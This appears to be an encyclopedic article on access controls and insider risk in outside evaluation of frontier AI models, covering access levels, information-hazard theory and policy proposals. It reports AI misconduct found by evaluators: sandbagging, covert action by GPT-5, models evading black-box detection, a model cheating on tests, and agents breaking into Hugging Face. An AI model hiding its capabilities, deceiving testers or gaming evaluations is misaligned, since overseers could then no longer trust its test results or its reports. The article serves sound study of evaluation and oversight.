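# Access controls, pseudonymity and insider risk in AI safety research and evaluation

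## What is restricted, from whom, and why

Access controls in AI development are the rules and technical barriers a company uses to limit who may use its models, handle the files that contain them, or learn how it built them, and what anyone may publish about their dangers. Leading AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, apply them to outsiders and to much of their own staff. The controls guard against theft and misuse. They also determine whether anyone else can check a company's statements about safety, because outside researchers can test only what the company lets them access.

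Insider risk is the danger that someone with authorised access, such as an employee, contractor or visiting evaluator, will leak or misuse the information or systems it covers. A pseudonym is a lasting name other than a person's legal one. A researcher or employee may want one if they could lose a job for voicing criticism.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons why the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Both reasons can apply to the same document, and an outsider who is refused access often cannot tell which reason led to the refusal.

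### Use, weights, methods and findings

Use is the form of access that ordinary people have. They send a model text and get text back, through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the company's machines. Companies restrict who can use some models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models (the most capable of their time), mentions some models that come with identity checks on customers and others to which governments restrict access. These restrictions are meant to keep a capable model from helping someone carry out, for example, a cyberattack. Access is also a target for thieves. In March 2026, an attacker stole a key to METR's account for public models and ran up about $600,000 worth of usage over three weeks. If a company allows no outside use before release, nobody outside can warn of a dangerous ability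 before the public has it, and outside testers must work on the commercial product. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the product's safety filters can hide what the model can do, and that limits on the number of requests can leave too few results for sound statistics.

A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the company's filters and can retrain it. Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, told VentureBeat in late 2023 that he spent almost half his time protecting the file containing them, and that he worried less about its commercial value than about the technology reaching irresponsible hands. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy think tank, argued that weights also need protection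 because a thief gets the product of enormous spending on computing, data and design for a tiny fraction of the cost. But Rishi Bommasani, Percy Liang and their co-authors at Stanford and Princeton argued at the time that evidence of added risk from openly released weights was still limited, and that openness made models easier to scrutinise. Without the weights, outsiders cannot freely study the mechanisms inside a model, and they can repeat a test on an old version only if the company keeps it running.

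Algorithmic insights are the methods behind a model, including its architecture and how the company selects data and trains on it. A competitor could copy them, and an attacker could exploit what they reveal about safety training. People can also remember them easily, and Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who reviews several companies might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Restricting these methods makes outside scrutiny harder because a model acquires its tendencies during training, including any tendency to mislead its testers. A person with knowledge of past dealings between companies and evaluators said in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that what companies treat as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge risk.

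The last restricted category is findings about risk. Full transcripts of a company's internal tests may contain information about particular pathogens or weak points in its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues also list reputational damage among the harms of a leak, though this affects the company rather than the public. Evaluators restrict information too. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, starts every new project at its highest level of secrecy, and anyone who wants to lower that level must justify the change. While findings stay restricted, readers cannot tell whether a reassuring result came from a badly run test. Nor can they tell whether it is selective. A company may, for instance, report only results with the safeguards switched on, which makes a system look less dangerous than it would be once somebody found a way around them.

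Leaks from some of these categories are easier to repair than leaks from others. METR could cancel its stolen key, but nobody can recall a copied file or make a competitor forget a training method.

### The people concerned

Employees are the closest to restricted material, but few of them see all of it. Under a need-to-know rule, each person gets only the information their task requires. According to VentureBeat, Meta committed to limiting access to the weights of its unreleased frontier models to staff whose jobs require it. Contractors, who may prepare training data or advise on security, can have some of the same access for a shorter time. Employees can be a security risk, but they are also sources of information for outside scrutiny. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers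 worry it won't be enough* (2026), "They help you find your blind spots."

Outside evaluators test a company's models or examine its precautions without being part of the company. METR, a nonprofit, estimates how long and difficult a task a model can complete on its own, and whether a company could lose control of it. Apollo Research studies whether models could covertly work against their developers. Redwood Research, another nonprofit, joined METR in investigating how OpenAI's agents came to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an agreement to spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and manipulation. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, but this does not always give it an advantage over the private groups. According to Charnock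 and colleagues, both it and Apollo had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Users see the finished product, and the public sees mainly what companies and evaluators choose to publish. Yet the public may bear more of the risk. Heather Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told VentureBeat that misuse of open weights is most likely to hurt its targets, such as victims of deepfake identity scams, rather than the people who downloaded the model.

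Information is confidential when the people who hold it must keep it within an agreed group, usually under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). METR (2026) described six levels of confidentiality among its staff. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which colleagues use even when they both know which model they mean. Only the researchers working on a model's evaluation may read its output. METR also warns staff against confirming that they do *not* have access to a model, since enough denials would identify the one they can access.

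The vocabulary needs more precision when applied to people. The sources who told Reuters about the negotiations between evaluators and companies declined to be named. Reuters knows who they are and keeps their identities confidential. They are anonymous to readers because no name connects their words to a person or to anything else they have said. A pseudonymous researcher signs all her work with the same invented name. This lets readers judge her record without knowing who she is, but it also gives anyone trying to identify her more evidence to work with.

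Redaction is the removal of information from a report before publication. After METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, staff member Lucas Sato listed what had been removed: details of a checklist of company assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He added that none of it affected the conclusions. Readers could not check this, but they knew roughly what was missing.

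### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) applies a scale from software testing to AI. An evaluator with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. An evaluator with white-box access can inspect or alter the model's weights, its activations (the numbers the model computes while processing an input) and its gradients (which show how a small change in each weight would change the result).

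Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access. It can include the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer and that companies often hide from customers. It can also include fine-tuning, which is further training on examples the evaluator chooses, or a version of the model without safeguards. Researchers disagree about the boundaries. Charnock and colleagues count the chain of thought and the version without safeguards as black-box access, because the evaluator still reads only outputs, while Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access. A reader therefore learns little from the term "grey-box access" until the evaluator lists what she received, which is one reason researchers have proposed numbered access levels.

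Casper and colleagues add outside-the-box access, meaning information about how the company made and deployed the model: source code, training data, documentation, and internal test results. An evaluator can have much of this information without access to the model's internals, or the reverse.

### One question, asked with each kind of access

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model is hiding a capability, and the model scores poorly on a test of hacking skill. The model may lack the skill, refuse because of its safety training, or underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

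With black-box access she can set the model tasks, count its successes and compare the score with what she would expect from earlier models. METR did this as one part of its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. A result so close to the trend is evidence against the model hiding much of its skill, although a series of models that all held back to a similar degree would also produce a smooth trend. Scores can also overstate a model's skill. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Black-box tests can also miss a model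 that imitates a weaker one. The red team in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) built such models, and they evaded black-box detection.

This evaluator could leak that an unreleased model exists, how well it performs, and any prompts she has found that defeat its safeguards, but she has nothing that would let a thief rebuild the model.

Grey-box access lets a tester check the model's chain of thought for a plan to fail, which would show that it was underperforming deliberately. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. Access to a version without safety training helps the tester separate refusal from inability. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 acted covertly in 2.46% of cases, averaged over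 24 test environments, while the version trained only to be helpful did so in 28.36%. Those figures measure deceptive conduct rather than skill, but they show how much a tester can miss if she sees only the model that customers get. She can also fine-tune the model on correct solutions, if she has them, and see whether its score jumps.

She can therefore do more harm. An attacker who stole her key to the unguarded version would have a model that does not refuse harmful requests. If the company lets her see the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, she may be able to work out the model's size and parts of its architecture, as Charnock and colleagues warn.

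With white-box access, she doesn't have to rely on what the model writes. She can train a probe, a small detector that reads the activations, to search for signs of deception or of knowledge that doesn't appear in the output. Probes are still hard to trust; the auditors in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* found theirs promising but struggled to calibrate and validate them. Unrestricted white-box access would also let her copy the weights. To prevent this, Casper and colleagues propose "de facto white-box" access, in which she sends her analysis programs to the company's servers and the weights stay there. This prevents the simplest kind of theft, but activations and gradients can still help a skilled person reconstruct parts of a model.

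Even then, training may have taught the model to write reasoning that looks innocent, and the model's present state may not reveal how it got there. When METR asked OpenAI about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the company replied that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities and had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR relied on these statements without verifying them, and called its own evidence against sandbagging weak. To verify them, an evaluator would need training records and conversations with the engineers, and might also need earlier checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in training.

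METR sorts the company data it works with into four classes by sensitivity. The most sensitive class holds architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents. Hidden reasoning and keys to models without safeguards fall in the second. Information about how a model was trained is thus more closely guarded than the model without its safeguards, which is a large part of the case for embedded evaluators, who work inside a company under agreed conditions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives as its example the Hugging Face break-in, in which the problem arose much earlier in development than the final checkpoint, so no test of that checkpoint could have caught it.

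### History to early 2024

The modern debate over withholding models began with GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI released only the smallest version at first. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that OpenAI feared people would use the larger versions to fabricate news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It released those versions in stages over nine months, ending with the full model of 1.5 billion parameters, after finding minimal evidence of misuse. For later models, OpenAI kept the weights and sold access through an interface. Other developers' restrictions did not last. In 2022, Stability AI initially offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The weights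 of Meta's language model LLaMA leaked in March 2023, and that July Meta itself released the weights of its successor, Llama 2.

Once companies kept model weights private, outside testers needed the companies to grant them access. METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested early versions of GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but could not fine-tune the model and never had access to the version that OpenAI released. METR later asked people not to call this work, or its similar work on Anthropic's Claude, an audit, because all of it took place under NDA and METR had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies. Casper and colleagues surveyed the field in January 2024 and found that, as far as the public record showed, companies had given outside testers black-box access and limited documentation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) still described black-box access as typical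 of most third-party evaluations.

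## Theoretical arguments for secrecy and for openness

Before OpenAI held back GPT-2, philosophers had written at length about whether some knowledge is too dangerous to share. How far their arguments apply to an AI company depends on what the company wants to keep secret. For example, a good reason to hide a training method may not justify hiding evidence that the resulting model deceives its testers.

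### Information hazards

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Information Hazards* (2011) by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. He defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb, because a capable developer can work out the details. Even a demonstration that something is possible can help a rival, who then knows that the effort may succeed. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a dangerous possibility that is already public, because attackers have many options to search through and experts who publicly worry about one of them help attackers find it.

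In these terms, a model's weights are a data hazard, since a thief can run them without understanding how the company trained the model. A training method simple enough for an engineer to explain in conversation is an idea hazard. A report that names the one attack a company's safeguards fail to stop may be an attention hazard, even if old papers describe the attack.

Bostrom himself gave several of the best replies. He did not try to measure how common or serious these harms are, and he thought it was often right to carry on as if the hazard did not exist. Clumsy suppression can also backfire. The British government's attempt to ban the memoir *Spycatcher* in the 1980s turned a dull book into a bestseller. Bostrom also warned that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He quoted Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that people inside a culture of secrecy owe much of their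 power to their access to secrets, and so tend to see publication as a danger.

Bostrom's list of information hazards includes an "embarrassment hazard", the damage a person or firm suffers when an unflattering fact comes out. Few people outside a company would accept this as a reason for silence about a failed safety test. Calling a disclosure an information hazard therefore does little to justify secrecy until the company says who would be harmed and how. The case for keeping internal discussions private is stronger. He cited a study of the US Federal Reserve's monetary policy committee, which found that members voiced less dissent after the committee began to publish detailed transcripts. A company could reasonably keep its safety debates confidential for that reason and still publish the test results.

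### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when several people hold the same secret and any of them can release it alone, it will come out too often, even if they all care only about the common good. Each person estimates, with some error, whether release would do more good than harm. The most optimistic person decides for everyone, much as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

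If each of N people has a probability p of wrongly judging that releasing a secret is a good idea, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With 20 people and a 5% chance each, that is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. With six people it is about 26%. This is the mathematical case for need-to-know rules, since cutting access from 20 people to six more than halves the risk without making anyone more trustworthy.

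The independence assumption is unrealistic because colleagues read the same briefings and share an employer, so they tend to be wrong together. Suppose the briefing is sound 90% of the time, in which case nobody would release the secret, and misleading 10% of the time, in which case each person has a 50% chance of releasing it. Each person's overall risk is still 5%, but the chance of a release is now about 10%, whether 20 people know the secret or six. Shrinking the group would achieve almost nothing, and the company would do better to check its briefings.

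A majority's agreement is also weaker evidence when its members are likely to make the same errors. If 19 of 20 employees oppose disclosure because they all trust the same internal memo, their agreement is no more evidence against the dissenter's view than the memo alone.

Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. They can pool their evidence, or each can require a larger estimated benefit before acting. In one worked example, where the typical error in an estimate is 1 unit, a member of a group of two should act only if the estimated benefit exceeds 0.54 units, and a member of a group of four only if it exceeds 1 unit.

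The curse also works in reverse when any one member of a group can block an action, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto. If a safety warning needs the approval of 20 reviewers, each with an independent 5% chance of wrongly refusing, there is a 64% chance that a justified warning stays unpublished. A company has this problem if it gives its legal, security and communications staff a veto each over safety reports, and an argument for caution about leaks does not justify that arrangement.

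Other objections draw on history. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, points out that Bostrom and his co-authors themselves doubted that history would have gone better if everyone had conformed. Their examples include Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, the US government's secret history of the Vietnam War. They answered that other pressures have usually held dissenters back, so the curse may have pushed the number of lone initiatives closer to the right level. A commenter on the essay made the more damaging point that the model assumes everyone acts for the common good. Many of the people who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in the conduct the papers exposed.

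Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, replied that institutions often manage the curse already. For example, a chemist can safely send a doubtful drug candidate forward because later trials are designed to catch side effects. But Armstrong thought the curse mattered most for rare catastrophes, under-regulated areas and new technologies, and he placed future AI in all three categories.

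The unilateralist's curse does the most damage when nobody can undo the action. It is therefore a strong argument against letting any one of many people release a model's weights. It is a much weaker argument against disclosing a safety failure, because the company can publicly correct a mistaken warning and the people who prefer silence may benefit from it.

### A race in which knowledge adds danger

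Information can also change how a company's competitors behave. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

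In the model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model is then solved for its Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same safety level. A small cut in a team's safety level improves its chance of winning but makes disaster more likely if it would have won anyway. These effects balance at a safety level of s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) exceeds 1, teams choose full safety.

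If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks because they would otherwise probably lose. The danger is greatest when every team is weak, since the winner will then be a team that took those risks.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the leader's advantage over the second team, Δ, matters. The second team can still win by cutting its safety to more than Δ below the leader's, so the leader lowers its own safety to s = Δ/e, the point at which the second team no longer finds this worthwhile. With e = 1 and Δ = 0.3, the leader's AI has only a 30% chance of being safe.

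The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 0% | 60% | 50% |
| Their own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 42% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model. Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when there is less enmity and a smaller range of capabilities. The number of teams also affects the risk. At e = 1 and µ = 2, five teams that know nothing about each other are in more danger (60%) than two teams that know everything (42%).

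Total ignorance is hardly an option for companies that test their own models constantly. Armstrong and colleagues thought it realistic in 2013 because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. The practical choice now is between private and public knowledge, and neither is always better in their model. They acknowledged that secrecy can prevent rivals from building the trust they need for an agreement to slow down, but the teams in the model have no way to make such an agreement.

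The harmful information in this model is about which team is ahead. The model assumes that every team already knows exactly how likely a disaster is at each level of safety, so publishing a safety test would teach them nothing. It therefore gives teams a reason to hide capabilities in some circumstances, but not to hide risks.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Critics of OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 borrowed their arguments from computer security, where researchers commonly publish software flaws after giving the maker time to fix them. A University of Washington team released Grover, a fake news generator, arguing that attackers could build their own and defenders needed one to study. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile.

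Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, doubted that the comparison between publishing AI research and disclosing software vulnerabilities holds. Publication helps attackers only if they can use the research and would not have obtained it anyway. The people who gain most are in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the work but not to discover it. Who benefits also depends on what is released. A scientific insight may help a strong team that had narrowly missed it, while trained weights help anyone who could not afford to train the model.

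Defenders also need a fix they can distribute. Programmers can often patch a software flaw within weeks and send the fix out automatically. But criminals who used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone exploited people's trust in familiar voices, which no update can remove. Detection may not solve the problem either. The Grover team found that fake articles that got past its detector were harder to catch afterwards, unless the team trained the detector on many of them.

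Shevlane and Dafoe argued that a few governments might discover unpublished findings on their own, but many weaker attackers would not. They also argued that researchers should ask what policy they would want the whole field to follow, rather than justify publishing a result on the grounds that somebody else soon will. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

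They deliberately left out the other benefits of publication, including the public's ability to hold laboratories to account, and concentrated on people who misuse AI on purpose. The balance can shift when the fault lies in the AI system itself. If a researcher finds that a training method teaches models to deceive, other developers can use the finding to change their methods, and an attacker gains little from it. A trick for defeating safeguards is a harder case, because a company can fix a model on its own servers but not the copies people have already downloaded.

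### Openness about what?

Bostrom returned to the subject in 2017. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* treats openness about code, scientific ideas, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals as separate choices. He expected more openness to do good in the short term, mainly by spreading useful technology at little cost. It would also help companies recruit, since talented researchers want to publish and build a reputation.

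He worried about the period when advanced AI arrives. If competitors share their code and scientific ideas, their progress may be so close that no team can win while using a safety method that takes extra time or reduces performance. He thought openness about capabilities might have the same effect. He thought openness about safety techniques and goals was better, because outsiders could contribute to the safety work and supervise the organisation's plans.

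One document can contain both information worth publishing and information worth withholding. If a company's test shows that its model can help design a pathogen, publishing the result would warn the public but also let competitors see how far the company has got. Someone might also learn from the transcript how to make the pathogen. The company could publish the finding and the test's general design while withholding the transcript. Evidence that a model tried to sabotage its own evaluation is usually much less useful to an attacker, so the case for withholding it is weaker.

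Publishing safety techniques can also help attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe noted that knowing how a detection system is designed can help an attacker evade it. This supports withholding some details of a monitoring system, but it does not justify hiding how often the system fails.

### The case against building advanced AI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI, once thought openness would make the AI race worse. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he explained why he had changed his mind. He defined AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guessed that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after achieving it, and predicted that they would hide AGI for longer while using it to build even stronger systems.

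Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for finding out whether the system was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and government officials would decide which warnings to take seriously, and they would hesitate to consult outside experts because each one might leak. Kokotajlo thinks such a group would probably end up with a dangerous system that it believed was safe. If the system were safe, the same few people would have unprecedented power.

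He now believes that competitors will race about as hard as they can regardless of what a company announces. Secrecy may also fail against the rivals who matter most. He notes that the Manhattan Project kept its work secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

He does not want companies to publish the weights. As a compromise, he proposes that they publish their internal models' scores and a safety case, a reasoned argument that the system is acceptably safe. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to the models in internal use, and employees could criticise the safety case publicly without prior approval.

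Readers on LessWrong raised serious objections to *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. One doubted that American companies spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. If their spying is less effective, publishing scores and opening up models could reveal to competitors which research directions work and help them attract investment. Another reader replied that this matters for safety only if a company with a longer lead would use it for precautions. Theory can't settle whether it would, and a company that asks for secrecy on these grounds should be able to say what it will do with the extra time.

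Another reader argued that publicity would not spread power, because it would stay with whoever sets the system's goals. Kokotajlo's proposals would indeed leave the decisions with the same small group. He expects more people to examine the evidence and join the debate, which should make errors easier to find but would not oblige anyone to correct them.

### Evidence before standards

After a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI systems acted against their developers' intentions, many people proposed that outside evaluators verify AI companies' safety claims. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, objects in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that most of these claims are too vague to verify. She believes that lasting safety will probably require industry-wide technical standards. Writing them requires a shared understanding of how great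 the risk of losing control of AI is, what companies are doing about it, and how well those measures work.

She therefore wants investigators to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Companies could then copy each other's precautions and test them on their own systems. She writes that companies learn such things mainly from public documents, because social and legal obstacles make it hard for competitors to share details in private. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from going faster than company employees do, could join the debate. They could also judge whether an evaluator's investigation was rigorous or friendly, which readers cannot tell from a verdict alone.

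Alternatively, evaluators could act as trusted intermediaries who read confidential material and report their conclusions. This would protect trade secrets, but everyone else would have to rely on the evaluators' judgement in a field with no settled methods for measuring the risk. Cotra concedes that a private exchange between companies would meet some of the need, but says people have tried it and found it very difficult.

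Her proposal has a drawback that she does not fully address. If a company describes its safety training in enough detail for a competitor to copy it, the description may also reveal how the company makes its models more capable. Bostrom's distinction between safety techniques and other scientific ideas is least helpful here, because the same training method may improve both safety and capability. Test results, failure rates and accounts of incidents carry less of this risk, so standards could draw on them first.

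Cotra accepts that some redaction of intellectual property is unavoidable. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in explained its methods but left out the investigators' prompts and code. Cotra thinks a careful reader can still interpret the findings about as well as she can.

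## Proposed levels of access for outside evaluators

Companies have to decide how much access to give outside evaluators. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't say what that means in practice, and companies and evaluators have had no shared terms for it. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three numbered levels of access. Four months later, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert set out the security risks of each kind of access in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank.

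Both proposals build on the 2024 argument by Casper and colleagues that black-box access is insufficient. An evaluator who can only send prompts can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, which she chooses by guessing where the danger lies. She may also misjudge why the model answered as it did. A company that accepts this argument still has to decide how much more access to give her, and for how long.

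### Model access, information and time

Charnock and colleagues separate three aspects of access. Model access is what the evaluator can do with the model. Model information is what the company tells her about the model's training data, the set-up of the finished product, the company's own test results and its safeguards. Evaluation time is how long she has, which can range from no time before release to more than 20 business days.

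One aspect of access can partly make up for another, but they are not interchangeable. An evaluator with little time can get more precise results from fewer tests if she can see the probabilities behind the model's answers. But if she can only send prompts, even a full description of the training data would not help her much in finding a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour. Extra documents are also of little use if she has only five days to read them.

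The three access levels (AL) combine these aspects, and each level includes everything in the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Prompts and replies, chain of thought, checkpoints, a version without safety training, safety filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control over how the model picks words, word probabilities, the filters' responses | Activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any goal she defines, direct access to the filters |
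| Training data | Excluded sources, potentially dangerous topics, areas covered in safety training | Nothing | Detailed contents, and how the company selected them |
| Finished product | Standing instructions to the model, its tools and permissions | Tool connections and settings | Design of the software that lets the model act in steps |
| Company's own tests | Statements about the results, including conflicting ones | Detailed description of methods | Full reports and transcripts |
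| Safeguards | List of safeguards, their design and performance | Nothing | Filter thresholds, safety training data, staff access rules |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

At AL1, an evaluator can find obvious weaknesses and switch off the filters to see how much the product's safety depends on them. But she can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model gives useful help with a dangerous request 1% of the time, an evaluator who makes the request 100 times has a 37% chance of never seeing it.

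AL2 makes this kind of false negative less likely, where the evaluator fails to detect a danger. An evaluator who can see the probabilities of possible next words can calculate how likely a particular answer is by multiplying the probabilities of its words, without waiting for the answer to appear. This works well for multiple-choice questions but less well for tasks such as writing an attack program, which have too many possible solutions to add up. Fine-tuning helps with those tasks because it can bring out abilities that prompts alone do not. AL2 also adds a security risk, because the evaluator now has training examples and methods for defeating safeguards that would help an attacker if they leaked.

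At AL3, an evaluator can also alter the model's activations directly and look for states that produce harmful behaviour, even if she cannot find a prompt that leads to them. This may uncover hidden abilities, but it may also overstate the danger if no user could bring the model into such a state. The security risk is greatest at this level, since activations and gradients can reveal parts of the model. Charnock and colleagues expected AL3 to give the most accurate results, but they based this on work with open models because they knew at the time of no outside evaluator who had piloted white-box access on a closed one.

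More access can also reduce false positives, in which an evaluator overestimates a danger. With more time, she can repeat a test that gave a surprising result, and with more information about the product, she can check whether the model would have the tools it needs to cause the harm.

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for the largest jumps or when a decision to release the model depends on the evaluation. But the company chooses the level based on its own estimate of the risk, which the evaluation is supposed to check. A company that underestimates the risk would give the evaluator the access least likely to reveal the mistake.

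They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for companies today. They also reason that the benefits of wider access might outweigh its downsides, since companies often volunteer for outside assessments. But volunteering only shows that companies accept the downsides of the access they already grant.

### What the EU Code requires

The Code, published in July 2025, turns the EU AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models into more specific commitments. As Hurel and colleagues quote it, companies that sign it must give independent outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Where appropriate, this includes access to internal parts of the model and to versions without safeguards.

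Charnock and colleagues draw on four of its provisions:

- Measure 3.5 covers monitoring after release. Outside evaluators must get the versions with the fewest safeguards, along with their chains of thought.
- Appendix 3.2 concerns elicitation, the work of drawing out everything a model can do, including abilities it might hide.
- Appendix 3.3 requires evaluators to test how well safeguards work and whether someone could get around them.
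- Appendix 3.4 entitles evaluation teams to the training data, test sets and past results where these are appropriate to the risk and the method. It treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

Under the Code, "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively.

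The match is closest where the Code is specific, such as on the 20 days. But AL1 includes the version without safeguards in tests *before* release only because Charnock and colleagues extend Measure 3.5 to those tests, arguing that the security risks and costs are likely similar. A company could reply that a leak before release would also expose an unannounced product.

Charnock and colleagues' treatment of training data is harder to defend. Appendix 3.4 mentions the data itself, but AL1 and AL2 offer little more than lists of topics and sources, because no company appears to have given evaluators more. This lets what companies already do determine what they are required to do. White-box access raises a similar problem, because they place it beyond the state of the art. If the Code includes access to model internals where appropriate, an evaluator who needs activations to check for sandbagging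 could argue that the company must provide them now.

The levels also differ little in how much time they give evaluators. Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 as leaving too little time to repeat tests or design new ones, yet its minimum is the same as AL2's. That minimum would still be a large improvement for the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, who had less than a week.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation and that following best practice, or even the state of the art, does not guarantee compliance. A company therefore could not show that it complied with the Code just by announcing that it had provided AL1.

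### RUSI's map of the risks

Hurel and colleagues ask what could go wrong with each kind of access. Their study covers closed models and private evaluators, but not government regulators. They consulted 39 experts, partly through three online workshops held between October and December 2025. The participants included evaluators, security specialists and people from AI companies. Google supported the project.

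Their matrix has a column for each of eight dangers. Theft means obtaining a working copy of a model, either by taking its weights or by training another model on its replies. Rebuilding means learning enough about the company's methods to make something similar. Tampering means changing the model itself, and a safety bypass means getting around its safeguards without changing it. The remaining columns cover real-world harm done with the model, accidental leaks, stolen logins, and access that continues after the evaluation ends.

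| Access to | Theft | Rebuilding | Tampering | Safety bypass | Harmful use | Accidental leak | Stolen login | Lingering access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Internals (reading) | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Internals (altering) | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
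| Settings | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and connected software | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

"High" means that an attack would be much harder without this access. "Medium" means that the access helps an attacker substantially, and "low" means that it helps only indirectly.

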